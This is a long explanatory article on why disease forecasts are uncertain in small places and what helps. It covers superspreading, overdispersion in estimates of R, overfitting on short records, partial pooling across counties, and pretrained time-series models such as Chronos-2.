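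The two groups are less distinct when R is close to 1. A major outbreak also does not always overwhelm hospitals. Thompson and colleagues cite the English village of Eyam, where plague killed about 250 of perhaps 350 residents in 1665–1666. Later models suggest that no more than about 30 people were infected at once.

### Randomness over a whole epidemic

Outbreak sizes can differ widely even without superspreading. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *The uncertainty of infectious disease outbreaks is underestimated*, simulated a two-wave epidemic in which every parameter was known and the number of people each person infected followed a Poisson distribution. The second wave was smaller than the first on average, but its size varied more because chance differences in the first wave carried over into it. Most of the variance came from differences between individuals early in the epidemic,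 and later from variation that had built up in earlier generations.

They also fitted a model to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong and used it to simulate the outbreak again from the start. With transmission rates at the upper end of the plausible range, the outbreak could die out or grow to more than six times its actual size. At the lower end, the largest simulated outbreak was about the size of the real one. The sixfold figure therefore reflects uncertainty about the transmission rate as well as chance. In a forecast from day 60, when each infected person was infecting fewer than one other on average, allowing for chance made the uncertainty 1.3 times as large.

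Penn and colleagues conclude that superspreading matters less than how randomness accumulates as an epidemic grows. That may hold for a long epidemic, but superspreading still matters a lot over a single generation. In the table above, reducing k to 0.1 multiplies the spread in case counts by 3.6.

### Uncertainty about R

In practice, forecasters have to estimate R from earlier counts, which chance has also affected. A widely used method, implemented in the software package EpiEstim, assumes that new cases follow a Poisson distribution with a mean calculated from R and recent cases.

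In *Disease Momentum*, Johnson, Beiglböck and colleagues (2020) extended this method to allow for superspreading and applied it to Austria's reported COVID-19 cases from April to October 2020. They took k = 0.072 from research in India, because case counts alone contain too little information to estimate k and R together. Their intervals for R were two to three times as wide as those of the standard method. By May and June, when Austria was lifting its restrictions, the data could no longer rule out an R of 1 or more.

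The wider intervals gave better forecasts. Johnson and colleagues predicted average daily cases over the following week and checked how often the 90% intervals contained the outcome.

| Country | Standard method | With superspreading |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 38% | 79% |
| Croatia | 47% | 85% |
| Czechia | 32% | 69% |

Even the better intervals fell short of 90% coverage. The improvement doesn't prove that superspreading was the reason the original intervals were too narrow, because wider intervals would help with any source of extra variation. Testing changed and there were holidays during those months, and the model included neither.

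Johnson and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb for cases where k is small and R is near 1. The width of the interval for R is approximately

2z / √(k × number of cases used)

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. With their value of k, estimating R to within 0.1 either way takes about 3,800 cases, all from a period in which R stays constant. If every infection were reported, the city, with 1,000 a week, could estimate R to within about 0.14 from 13 days of data. The county, with five a week, would need 14 years to collect 3,800 cases.

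Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) show in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* that if the variance of the counts is φ times their mean, the standard method, which assumes Poisson counts, underestimates the standard error of R by a factor of √φ. They simulated 1,000 epidemics in each of several settings. With R at 1.5, the standard method's 90% intervals contained the true R 82% of the time when φ was 1.5, but only 50% of the time when φ was 6. Three methods that estimate the extra variation from the data came close to 90%.

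The researchers then reanalysed three real epidemics. For influenza in the US military in 2009–2010 and COVID-19 in Austria in 2021–2022, the counts were high and the Poisson intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. For Ebola in Guinea in 2014–2015, with far fewer cases, the Poisson intervals were wider but rarely included 1, so the epidemic appeared to be clearly growing or shrinking. The corrected intervals often did include 1. Němcová and colleagues caution that their methods can't separate superspreading from irregular reporting, since both make counts more variable.

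### Larger areas and better data

One possible way to reduce this uncertainty is to forecast for larger areas. Combining 200 counties like the one in the example gives a total of 1,000 infected people, and with k = 0.1 the relative spread falls from 147% to 10%. This works only for chance events that are independent between counties. A new variant or a public holiday affects all the counties at once, so its effects don't cancel out.

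The combined forecast might correctly predict 1,200 infections across the 200 counties in the next generation, but more than a quarter of the counties would have none and a few would have 30 or more. The total is useful to a state that buys tests for all the counties, or to a hospital that serves many of them, but a county health officer can learn little from it about what will happen locally.

In *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak from the Timing of Early Cases*, Craft, Beyer and Haydon (2013) tested whether better data would make outbreaks easier to predict, after conservationists asked when to vaccinate endangered Ethiopian wolves against rabies. They simulated outbreaks of a fatal disease in a population of 200, with R at 1.2 or 1.8, and gave their prediction methods the exact R, distributions of the incubation and infectious periods, and times of the first four deaths. One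 method classified outbreaks as major or minor from the gaps between deaths, and agreed with the actual outcomes no better than chance. The other matched each outbreak to simulated ones with similar death times and did only slightly better. Waiting for more deaths didn't solve the problem, because by then the outcome was usually obvious. In one version with R at 1.8, only 8% of outbreaks that reached five deaths stayed minor.

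However, the same simulations show that a direct count of infected animals could have improved the predictions. The true chance of a major outbreak ranged from below 10% to above 90%, depending on how many animals were incubating the disease or infectious at the fourth death. The timing of deaths revealed very little about those numbers, so more precise records of deaths could not have helped.

In *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading*, He and Jia (2025) used much richer data. They trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks, using data on how the infection was spreading through a network of contacts. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen outbreak that takes off than to a randomly chosen one that dies out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For simulated measles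 and COVID-19, their best model scored between 0.84 and 0.98, compared with 0.70 to 0.89 for a simple rule that raises an alarm at five cases.

Detailed contact data can therefore reduce uncertainty that seems irreducible from case counts alone. But the scores were highest when the model used data from a longer period of the outbreak, by which time more of the outcome was already settled. Health departments also rarely have a nearly complete map of contacts, and a model that can predict which outbreaks will take off still can't predict the exact number of cases next week.

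### Wide forecasts and poor ones

If chance limits accuracy, a large error doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was poor. Suppose two forecasters both know R in the earlier example of ten infected people with R = 1.2 and k = 0.1. One allows for superspreading and gives a median of 8 with an 80% interval of 1 to 28. The other assumes that everyone is equally infectious and gives a median of 12 with an 80% interval of 8 to 17.

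The first forecast's interval would contain the outcome 82% of the time and the second's only 29%, although the second forecast looks more useful. Scored by the WIS with this single interval, the first would average 5.6 and the second 7.3, where lower is better. The first forecast is about as good as these facts allow, but its median would still miss the outcome by almost nine infections on average, which is more than the median itself.

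A wide interval can also be a sign of a poor forecast. Němcová and colleagues note that overly cautious intervals can delay decisions. A good forecast's interval is as narrow as the evidence allows while still containing the outcome as often as it should. The machine learning ensemble LNQ-ens1 came close to this even in small US counties.

For a county with one infected person, the most useful forecast may be the probability of a major outbreak. *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks* (2025) notes that forecasters now largely use probabilities to describe whether a newly introduced pathogen will cause a large epidemic. A health department can weigh a one-in-six chance of a major outbreak against the cost of extra testing or contact tracing. The outcome in that one county can't show whether the figure was right, because a one-in-six chance allows for either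 result. Evaluators would have to collect many one-in-six forecasts and check whether about a sixth of the outbreaks became major.

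## Too little history to learn from

Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the disease spreads. A data-driven model can also fail because the past case counts it learns from contain too little information.

### Short records, low counts and few waves

"Small data" can mean that a record covers few weeks, has low counts, or contains few epidemic waves. Small counties often have all three problems, but other places have only some of them. By the end of May 2020, New York City had reported well over 100,000 COVID-19 cases, but its record covered only three months and one wave.

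Short records are common even for familiar diseases. The series of US influenza hospital admissions in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) covers about three seasons.

A long record can also be uninformative. Suppose a remote county has filed weekly reports for ten years and never had an outbreak. A model can learn from those 520 zeros what quiet weeks look like, but not how fast an outbreak would grow there or when it would peak. Even the chance of an outbreak remains uncertain, because ten years without one are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of up to 26%.

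The number of waves matters because each new one may differ from those before it. *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017) compares dengue forecasts for San Juan in Puerto Rico and Iquitos in Peru, which had far fewer past seasons on record. Most of the San Juan seasons the model had to forecast resembled earlier ones in starting level, peak size and peak week, but many of the Iquitos seasons did not, so the model had to extrapolate.

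### Chance, estimation error and bias

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

expected squared error = chance + estimation error + bias²

Chance is the variation that would remain even if the model forecast the true expected count. Estimation error arises because the model is fitted to one limited history, and a different history would have produced a different forecast. Bias is the gap between the true expected count and the model's average forecast across all the histories it could have been fitted to. For example, a rule that ignores growth will forecast too few cases, on average, whenever cases are growing.

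Two simple rules for forecasting next week's cases are to repeat last week's count or to average the last eight weeks. Suppose cases are growing by 10% a week, and the expected count next week is 200 in the city and 1 in the county. If counts vary only by Poisson chance, the squared errors are as follows, with the city's figures rounded to the nearest ten.

| Place and rule | Chance | Estimation error | Bias² | Total |
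|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, last week | 200 | 180 | 330 | 710 |
| City, eight-week average | 200 | 20 | 4,440 | 4,660 |
| County, last week | 1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 1.92 |
| County, eight-week average | 1 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.19 |

The eight-week average is by far the worse rule in the city because it lags behind the growth. It lags by the same percentage in the county, but it is the better rule there because the county's count for a single week is so unreliable.

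Low case counts make random variation larger relative to the count. They also increase estimation error, because the past data used to fit the model are noisy too. A short record mainly increases estimation error. With few waves on record, estimates of anything that only a wave can reveal, such as how quickly cases rise, are also less accurate. Having few waves can also bias forecasts, because a model fitted only to quiet weeks will tend to forecast another quiet week.

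### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its past data that will not recur. Panja and colleagues use 24 weekly observations to predict the next 12, so each training example covers 36 weeks. A record of 120 weeks provides 85 examples, but neighbouring examples share 35 of their 36 weeks. Only three examples can fit in the record without overlapping, and all 85 together give the model only 96 different weeks to predict.

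Even a small neural network has far more adjustable numbers, called weights, than there are weeks of data. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a series one step at a time, updating its internal memory at each step. With one layer of 128 units and a single series as input, it has 66,560 weights, nearly 700 for each of the 96 weeks. Such a network could fit the past data almost perfectly and still forecast badly.

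The number of weights somewhat overstates the risk of overfitting, because modellers usually stop training early or penalise implausible solutions. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (Arık, Li and colleagues, 2020) combines machine learning with a compartmental model of US states and counties, and penalises estimates of R above 5. Arık, Li and colleagues still warned that the model could overfit early in an epidemic, when past data may contain too little information about what comes next.

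Overlapping examples also make overfitting harder to detect. Researchers normally hold back some data for testing. If they pick the test examples at random, each may share 35 weeks with a training example, and a model that has memorised the record will look accurate. Holding back the most recent weeks is safer, but the last fifth of a 120-week record is only 24 weeks. That is enough for two separate 12-week forecasts, so which model scores best depends largely on luck.

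*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes how Lauer and colleagues tried 202 regression models for the yearly incidence of dengue haemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces, using 760 observations from 2000 to 2009. The model that fitted those data best had 14 predictors. When the researchers left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others, the best model had five. When they tested the models on data they had kept aside from 2010 to 2014, the best model had only one predictor, and its error was about 20% lower than that of a simple ten-year median. The 760 observations came from only ten years, so they gave the models less to learn from than 760 independent observations would have.

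*Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) explains the same problem theoretically. With plenty of data, a model averages out the noise in similar examples, but if data are few or the model is very large, it memorises individual examples, and its error depends on how close the new situation is to the nearest one. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* describes a similar problem in a method that forecast US influenza by stretching and shifting the curves of past seasons. The method tended to "latch" onto one past season and copy its shape, but as the researchers added more seasons, this happened less often and the forecast error fell.

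### Large regions in a shared model

Many forecasters train one model on all regions, which gives it more examples. However, training reduces the total error across regions, and most of that total usually comes from large ones. A 10% miss is 1,000 cases in a region with 10,000 cases, but only one case in a region with 10. The miss in the large region therefore counts a thousand times as much if training uses absolute error, and a million times as much if it uses squared error.

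Arık and colleagues trained their model with squared error. They state that places with high case counts dominate the learning when all locations have equal weight. They add that this is often desirable, and their aim was accuracy for the nation as a whole.

Large regions should have some of this influence, because their counts are less noisy and tell us more about how epidemics grow. If Poisson variation were the only source of error, dividing each squared error by the expected count would be the most efficient method, and the large region's 10% error would still have 1,000 times the weight of the small region's. The imbalance also does little harm to forecasts for small regions if epidemics follow the same pattern everywhere. It makes those forecasts worse when small regions behave differently, for instance because outbreaks reach them later.

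One remedy is to scale each region's counts by dividing them by their typical size. Many models already do this to their inputs but convert the forecasts back into cases before calculating the error, which restores the imbalance between regions with many cases and regions with few. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) with three artificial wave-shaped series, the largest ten times the size of the smallest. The model learned the largest series 50 times as fast as the smallest. When they calculated the error on the scaled values, it learned all three at a similar pace.

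For models trained on large, mixed collections of series, the change reduced the average scaled error in all 24 comparisons on real data from many fields. A second score, which gives more weight to large series, got worse in three. For ordinary neural networks trained on smaller collections, the scaled error fell by only 1.9% on average, so the 50-fold gap in the artificial example is a poor guide to the practical benefit.

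Scaling also magnifies chance variation in small places. If a county has reported one case in 12 weeks and then reports another, that week's count is 3.3 standard deviations above the county's average. In the city, an equally large jump on this scale would be about 47 cases. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) points out that a region has no history from which to calculate a scale when it has just begun reporting.

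That paper's alternative includes training on log(1 + y), where y is the count. As with log-scale scoring, a 10% miss then counts about the same for 10 cases as for 10,000. But the forecasts are too low when converted back to counts, because the average of the logarithms converts to less than the average count. If the county's counts follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the converted forecast is 0.77. For 200 such counties, the forecasts would add up to 155 cases instead of 200. In the city, the forecast would be too low by about a quarter of 1%.

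Modellers can also give small regions more weight directly, which Arık and colleagues say would be easy in their system. This increases the influence of noisy counts on the model, and modellers have to choose the weights. In *SPADE-S*, Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found no easy compromise between high- and low-selling products when they forecast sales for a large online retailer. Forecasts for the best-selling products were too low when they drew training examples at random, and forecasts for the slowest-selling ones were too high when they drew more examples from products with higher sales.

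It is unclear how much this imbalance contributed to poor county forecasts during the pandemic. In the audit by Abrar and colleagues, deep learning models had the smallest gap between large metropolitan and non-metropolitan counties, which suggests that the imbalance was not the main cause.

### Runs of zeros

Zeros also cause problems because many standard calculations use division or logarithms. The county's eight invented counts were 1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 1. To calculate weekly growth rates, a forecaster would divide each count by the one before and take the logarithm. Three of the seven divisions are by zero, and two give a ratio of zero, which has no logarithm. The only usable ratios are 1/2 and 1/3. A model that dropped the others would estimate that cases always fall, although the series has no trend.

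Adding 1 to every count, as evaluators do for log-scale scores, makes all the ratios usable. But a rise from 0 cases to 1 then looks like a doubling, whether it marks the start of an outbreak or is just chance.

A common measure of forecast accuracy, the mean absolute scaled error, divides a model's error by the average error of a rule that repeats an earlier count. In a long run of zeros that rule is always right, so the divisor is zero and the measure is undefined.

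Zeros also undermine vector autoregression, which predicts each region's count from the recent counts of all regions. If a region reported no cases during the training period, its effect on other regions can't be estimated from the data, and the standard equations have no unique solution. One or two isolated cases are enough to produce a solution, but the estimates of that region's effect then depend on those cases alone. With 29 regions, as in the Mexican Zika data, even a model that uses only the previous week's counts has 870 coefficients. Panja and colleagues left this method out of their benchmark because of the zeros.

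More flexible models can produce a forecast, but it may be useless. The median is the forecast that minimises absolute error, so a model trained to minimise that error can do well by always forecasting zero for a region that reports no cases in most weeks. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* reports that decision-tree models trained this way settled on a nearly constant forecast close to zero. When Wolff and colleagues ran simulations that raised the share of zeros in a simple neural network's input from none to 90%, the 80% intervals around its forecasts narrowed and moved towards zero. Used for county forecasts, such a model would produce its narrowest intervals, close to zero, for the counties whose data contain the least information about outbreaks.

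### When old data stop applying

A new variant, a vaccine or a change in testing policy can make old counts misleading. Using only recent data reduces the resulting bias but increases estimation error. *Online detection and quantification of epidemics* describes the same trade-off for seasonal influenza, where including more past seasons improves estimates of the seasonal pattern but makes it harder to capture recent trends. Models of influenza deaths typically use data from the previous five years.

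The trade-off is much harsher where counts are low. Suppose the average number of cases drifts by 1% a week and a forecaster estimates the current level by averaging recent weeks. If weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the forecaster does best by averaging about 5 weeks in the city and 27 in the county. The typical error is then about 4% in the city and 24% in the county. After a sudden change that makes all earlier data worthless, the county would need 200 weeks of new counts to estimate its level as precisely as the city could in one week.

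Arık and colleagues let their model give more weight to recent observations, but it could still miss very rapid changes in trend. With little data, it can also be hard to tell that anything has changed. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, developed a way to correct a model's forecasts using its past mistakes. They warn that it is hard to check whether the model still makes the same mistakes when there are few past forecasts, and that an outdated correction could make its forecasts worse.

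### Whether simple models solve the problem

Forecasters can use a simpler model where data are limited. A simpler model has fewer parameters to estimate, which reduces estimation error, but it adds bias if it omits something important. The simpler model forecasts better when the added bias is smaller than the estimation error it avoids.

Suppose cases are 5% above average in cold weeks and 5% below in mild ones. Leaving temperature out of a regression adds the square of 5% of the average count to the expected squared error. Including it adds roughly the variance due to chance divided by the number of weeks in the record. If the chance variation is Poisson, including temperature improves forecasts after 2 weeks of data in the city, but only after 400 weeks, nearly eight years, in the county. Until then, including it makes the county's forecasts worse, even though temperature changes cases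 by the same percentage in both places.

Experiments with real series also show that the best forecasting method depends on how much data there is. *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2019) compared five statistical and five machine learning methods on 90 series from several fields, adding one observation at a time. For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods were better on average with up to about 144 observations, which would be almost three years of weekly counts, and machine learning was better with more. For forecasts of the next 18 steps, machine learning only matched the statistical methods, even with close to 1,000 observations. The study did not include neural networks, so 144 observations is not a general threshold.

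Rumack and colleagues tested two versions of their correction on 27 influenza forecasting models. The version that could take only a limited range of shapes improved the average score with two past seasons of training data, while the more flexible version needed four. Two seasons provided roughly 150 past forecasts and four provided roughly 300, but only because the researchers combined 11 locations.

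Compartmental models have few unknowns, but Rodríguez and colleagues still list sparse data as a weakness of these models, as well as of standard neural networks for sequences. Data from past waves helps compartmental models too. *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* used patterns from earlier seasons to adjust a compartmental model's forecasts. The WIS was four times lower for the timing of the peak and two times lower for its size than with a standard method of fitting the model to the current season.

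## Borrowing data from other regions and diseases

Forecasters can make up for a county's short or empty record with data from places that have had more cases. The simplest method is a weighted average that takes one line of arithmetic, and some of the newest are neural networks trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated epidemics. All these methods assume that places or diseases are alike in some respect, and they can make forecasts worse when that assumption is wrong.

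### Partial pooling

Suppose a county of 5,000 people has reported no cases for four weeks. Its own data give a rate of zero, so a forecast based only on them would predict no cases indefinitely. Using the average rate across all counties, say 20 cases per 100,000 people a week, would ignore the county's own data. Partial pooling estimates a rate between the two, giving more weight to a county's own data the more data it has.

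The standard version for counts treats the shared rate as if it were extra data, known as a prior. Let the prior be worth 50,000 person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week. At 20 per 100,000, that many person-weeks would contain 10 cases, so

estimated rate = (10 + local cases) / (50,000 + local person-weeks)

The county has no cases in 20,000 person-weeks, so its estimated rate is 10/70,000, or about 14 per 100,000 person-weeks. For a city of 1,000,000 with 400 cases in the same four weeks, the estimate is 410/4,050,000, or about 10.1 per 100,000, almost exactly the city's own rate of 10. Local data have 29% of the weight in the county's estimate and 99% in the city's.

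The figure of 50,000 depends on how similar we assume places are. In the usual model, true rates follow a gamma distribution, and a prior of this size corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 per 100,000 around the average of 20. If the standard deviation were 20, the prior would be worth only 5,000 person-weeks and the county's estimate would fall to 4 per 100,000. If it were 2, the prior would be worth 500,000 person-weeks and the estimate would be 19. Forecasters normally estimate the spread from all the regions together, since one county's record contains no information about it.

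### How much of the gap pooling can close

The table shows how much pooling would improve a forecast of next week's count under these assumptions. It gives expected squared errors for places with four weeks of local data, averaged over the rates such places might have, with counts varying only by Poisson chance.

| Place and method | Chance | Error in the estimated rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
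| County, own data only | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| County, shared rate only | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| County, partial pooling | 1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| City, own data only | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| City, shared rate only | 200 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| City, partial pooling | 200 | 49 | 249 |

Partial pooling adds a little bias but removes about 70% of the county's estimation error. The total squared error falls by only 14%, because most of it came from chance. The typical error falls from 112% of the county's average count to 104%, compared with 8% in the city. Forecasters can't tell from data collected elsewhere whether the county's few infected people will infect nobody or ten others next week.

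Pooling can help much more with quantities that are very hard to estimate from a small place's data alone, such as R. By Johnson and colleagues' rule of thumb, a county with five infections a week, all of them reported, would need more than 14 years of data to estimate R to within 0.1. Two hundred such counties would together have enough cases in four weeks, as long as R is the same in all of them.

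### Grouping similar counties

If counties differ too much to share one rate, a forecaster can pool data from only those that resemble each other. Nicholson, Beattie and colleagues (2022) proposed such groups early in the pandemic, in *A machine learning and clustering-based approach for county-level COVID-19 analysis*. They were concerned that large cities dominated national projections. By 6 September 2020, just 12 counties, less than 0.5% of US counties, had more than 20% of the country's cases.

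The researchers collected 160 characteristics of 3,106 counties. They trained several models to predict each county's COVID-19 cases and deaths per head from these characteristics alone, and kept the 20 most useful characteristics, which included weather, education, age, racial composition and population density. They then sorted the counties into nine groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. The largest group has 791 counties, and the smallest has 21 very densely populated ones, such as San Francisco and the Bronx. The researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgement, because standard criteria recommended anything from 2 to 15.

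Nicholson and colleagues made no forecasts over time, so their study can't show whether the groups would improve them. There is some reason to doubt it, because their best model explained 57% of the variation between counties in total cases per head up to October 2020, but only 35% of the variation in new cases per head over the latest month. Two counties with similar populations and similar totals can have their waves at different times, so a forecaster who pools their current case rates could be combining a county where cases are rising with one where they are falling.

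### Counties that have never reported a disease

*Learning from Neighbors with PHIBP* (Fong, James and Lee, 2025) used a more elaborate form of partial pooling to predict diseases in counties with no reported cases. In its model, the Poisson Hierarchical Indian Buffet Process (PHIBP), each disease has a shared rate across the state, and each county has its own rate that varies around it. The reported count then follows a Poisson distribution. The structure resembles the worked example, but the model covers many diseases at once and lets the amount of variation differ between counties.

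A count of zero can mean that a disease is absent, or that it is present at a low rate and happened to cause no reported cases. In 2023, California reported 144 cases of listeriosis, a bacterial infection usually caught from food, in only 28 of its 58 counties. At the statewide rate, a county of 5,000 people would report a case about once in 54 years, so decades of zeros there would be weak evidence that the disease was absent. PHIBP allows for both possibilities by giving such a county a range of plausible rates, some very close to zero.

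The researchers fitted the model to yearly counts of 36 less common diseases from 2001 to 2014 and tested it on 2015 to 2023. Several hundred county-disease pairs had no cases in the first period. The researchers plotted a sample of 12 of these pairs, and the model predicted some cases for them. The more flexible of the two versions they tried usually gave higher predictions, which were closer to the later counts.

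This shows that the model can avoid forecasts of zero, but not that it forecasts well. Fong and colleagues compared only the two versions of their own model. A useful comparison would be the statewide rate multiplied by the county's population, which also gives every county a non-zero forecast. The model treats the years as interchangeable, so it estimates how common a disease usually is in a county and can't predict when an outbreak will start.

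The study provides better evidence on where to borrow data from. The fitted model did not use the distances between counties, yet its estimates of the mix of diseases were most alike in nearby counties. The researchers found this pattern when they compared the other counties with Del Norte, in the far north, and with San Diego, in the far south.

### Training on other countries

A machine learning model can pool training examples from many regions instead of pooling their rates. The regions can then have different rates and waves at different times, as long as similar recent counts tend to be followed by similar changes.

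*Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on COVID-19 in Cyprus. The researchers trained two models, first on data from Cyprus alone and then on data from Cyprus and dozens of other countries, mostly European. The models were XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Both used 14 days of reported cases to forecast the next seven. The researchers took logarithms of the counts, and for the transformer they also rescaled each country's series so that countries with high counts would not dominate.

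The table gives the average percentage error in three test periods, along with that of the best of four simpler methods.

| Test period | XGBoost, Cyprus only | XGBoost, all countries | Transformer, Cyprus only | Transformer, all countries | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of the largest wave and the final wave | 27.4% | 24.5% | 32.4% | 24.1% | 31.2% |
| A period without waves | 25.3% | 19.2% | 28.7% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
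| The end of the series, in 2022 | 25.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

With data from Cyprus alone, the transformer did worse than the best simpler method in all three periods, and XGBoost did worse in two. With the other countries' data, both models did better than every simpler method in all three periods. The transformer's results also varied less between training runs. In the first period, the standard deviation of its error across 15 runs fell from 7.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

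Pooling data reduced XGBoost's error during waves, but the benefit was not confined to them. In the first test period, its error fell from 29.1% to 23.5% on days within a wave and rose slightly, from 25.0% to 25.9%, on other days. One might expect this pattern, since a national record contains many quiet days but few waves. But in the test period with no waves, pooling still reduced the error by about a quarter.

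Data from other countries could help even when their case counts had not risen and fallen with those of Cyprus. Komodromos and colleagues grouped the other countries by how closely their case counts correlated with Cyprus's. In the first test period, adding only the poorly correlated countries reduced XGBoost's error to 25.1% and the transformer's to 23.5%, the lowest of any combination. This is probably because a model can learn how waves grow and decline from a country whose waves came months earlier, even though the difference in timing lowers the correlation.

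This is encouraging evidence about short records, but it comes from one country and is of little use for judging forecasts where counts are low. Cyprus, unlike a county with one case a week, reported cases on every day of the test periods, and in the first period the forecasts were typically wrong by hundreds of cases a day.

### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models take pooling further. Developers train such a model once on a very large collection of mostly unrelated series, and forecasters then apply it to a new series with little or no further training. The assumption is that trends, cycles and sudden changes are similar enough across fields that training on retail sales, for example, can help forecast disease.

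*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, developed mainly at Amazon. Its 120 million weights are far too many to estimate from one county's record, but they were set in training, before the forecaster starts. The model rescales each series using that series' past values and produces a range of possible outcomes. It can also process several related series together, such as case counts from neighbouring countries, and use patterns in one to forecast another.

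Panja and colleagues ran the broadest test on epidemics, comparing 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, with 60 to 2,088 observations per series. Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, the only pretrained models in the comparison, ranked first and second overall. At the shortest horizon (7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months, depending on how often the data were reported), their average ranks were 2.0 and 2.4, and the next best model averaged 5.7.

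The results by dataset are more informative about small data. The table below includes all seven datasets with fewer than 100 observations and, for comparison, three longer ones with many zeros. The error is the mean absolute scaled error (lower is better) at the shortest horizon, averaged over the regions in each dataset.

| Dataset | Observations | Zeros | Chronos-2 | TimesFM | Best other model |
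|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Chile | 97 | 71% | 1.31 | 1.83 | 1.13 |
| Chikungunya, Brazil | 72 | 45% | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Dengue, Taiwan | 97 | 23% | 0.21 | 0.15 | 5.61 |
| Dengue, Argentina | 92 | 20% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| COVID-19, Spain | 65 | 7% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Zika, Colombia | 97 | 3% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| Tuberculosis, China | 60 | 0% | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Zika, Mexico | 136 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
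| COVID-19, China | 320 | 75% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| COVID-19, Australia | 1,271 | 61% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A pretrained model had the lowest error on six of the seven short datasets, so a short record alone was not an obstacle, and the three longer datasets show that zeros alone were not one either. Panja and colleagues conclude that the advantage of pretrained models becomes less consistent when a series is both short and full of zeros, but this rests on very few examples. In Chile, a neural network called DeepAR did better than both pretrained models, although Chronos-2 was the best model at the longest horizon on the measures in units of cases. In Brazil, TimesFM had the lowest scaled error, but several other models had lower root mean square errors.

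The size of the advantage is uncertain for several reasons. The researchers ran all the models with default settings and acknowledge that tuning could improve them. The datasets are public, so some may overlap with the data used for pretraining. The simple benchmark is also doubtful. Panja and colleagues describe it as a rule based on the last observation, but in Belgium its average error over seven days was 291 cases, compared with 4 to 12 for almost every other model. A rule that repeated the latest count would be unlikely to do so badly.

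The benchmark also scored only single-number forecasts, although ranges matter most where counts are low. Ansari and colleagues tested ranges using data from RespiCast, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's forecasting hub. They forecast rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection in 31 countries, from 67 starting dates between October 2024 and January 2026. They scored these forecasts with the WIS and compared them with the hub's ensemble, which combines forecasts from several specialist teams.

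Chronos-2, with no training for the task, performed about as well as the ensemble one week ahead and better at longer horizons, especially for acute respiratory infection. Forecasting the countries jointly improved the results. Much of this test was retrospective, because the first report on Chronos-2 appeared in 2025, and retrospective tests can overstate a model's accuracy if the data include later corrections. The published results also combine all 31 countries, so they don't show whether small countries gained more than large ones.

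Ansari and colleagues found a similar benefit outside epidemiology. On a benchmark of mostly short series, the model's forecasts showed an especially clear improvement when it processed related series together. The researchers suggest that when a series has little history, the model compensates by using patterns from the related series.

### Pretraining on epidemics

General-purpose models are trained mostly on series unrelated to disease. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* tests whether more closely related data would be better. The researchers forecast the percentage of US outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness in ten large regions, one to four weeks ahead. They pretrained a transformer called PatchTST on different kinds of data, then trained it on the influenza series.

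| Pretraining data | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.439 |
| California road traffic | 0.422 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.419 |
| About 100,000 series from many fields | 0.415 |
| Influenza hospital admissions | 0.412 |

Data on influenza admissions helped most, but even road traffic data gave more than half of the improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on time series in general rather than on disease data in particular. The total improvement was only 6%, perhaps because each region already had about 20 years of weekly data. The older versions of Chronos in the same study, which were not trained on the influenza series, had average errors of 0.683 or more. These errors are compatible with the strong results of pretrained models on short series, because a model trained on the task itself does better when it has plenty of data.

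Real epidemics provide limited training data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *T-LLM* that time series, unlike text or images, accumulate only as time passes. Simulation avoids this limit. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) generates millions of artificial outbreaks for training by combining 12 kinds of compartment and more than 20 kinds of transition between them.

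Dudlev, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe a similar collection of 500,000 outbreaks. Their simulator first generates the true infections, including superspreading and asymptomatic infection, and then the counts a health department would see after under-reporting and delays. By default, the simulated populations range from 5,000 to 40 million people. The forecasting model Mantis learned only from these simulations. According to Dudlev and colleagues, it was highly accurate on 16 real diseases without being fitted to any of them, and health agencies in several countries now use it.

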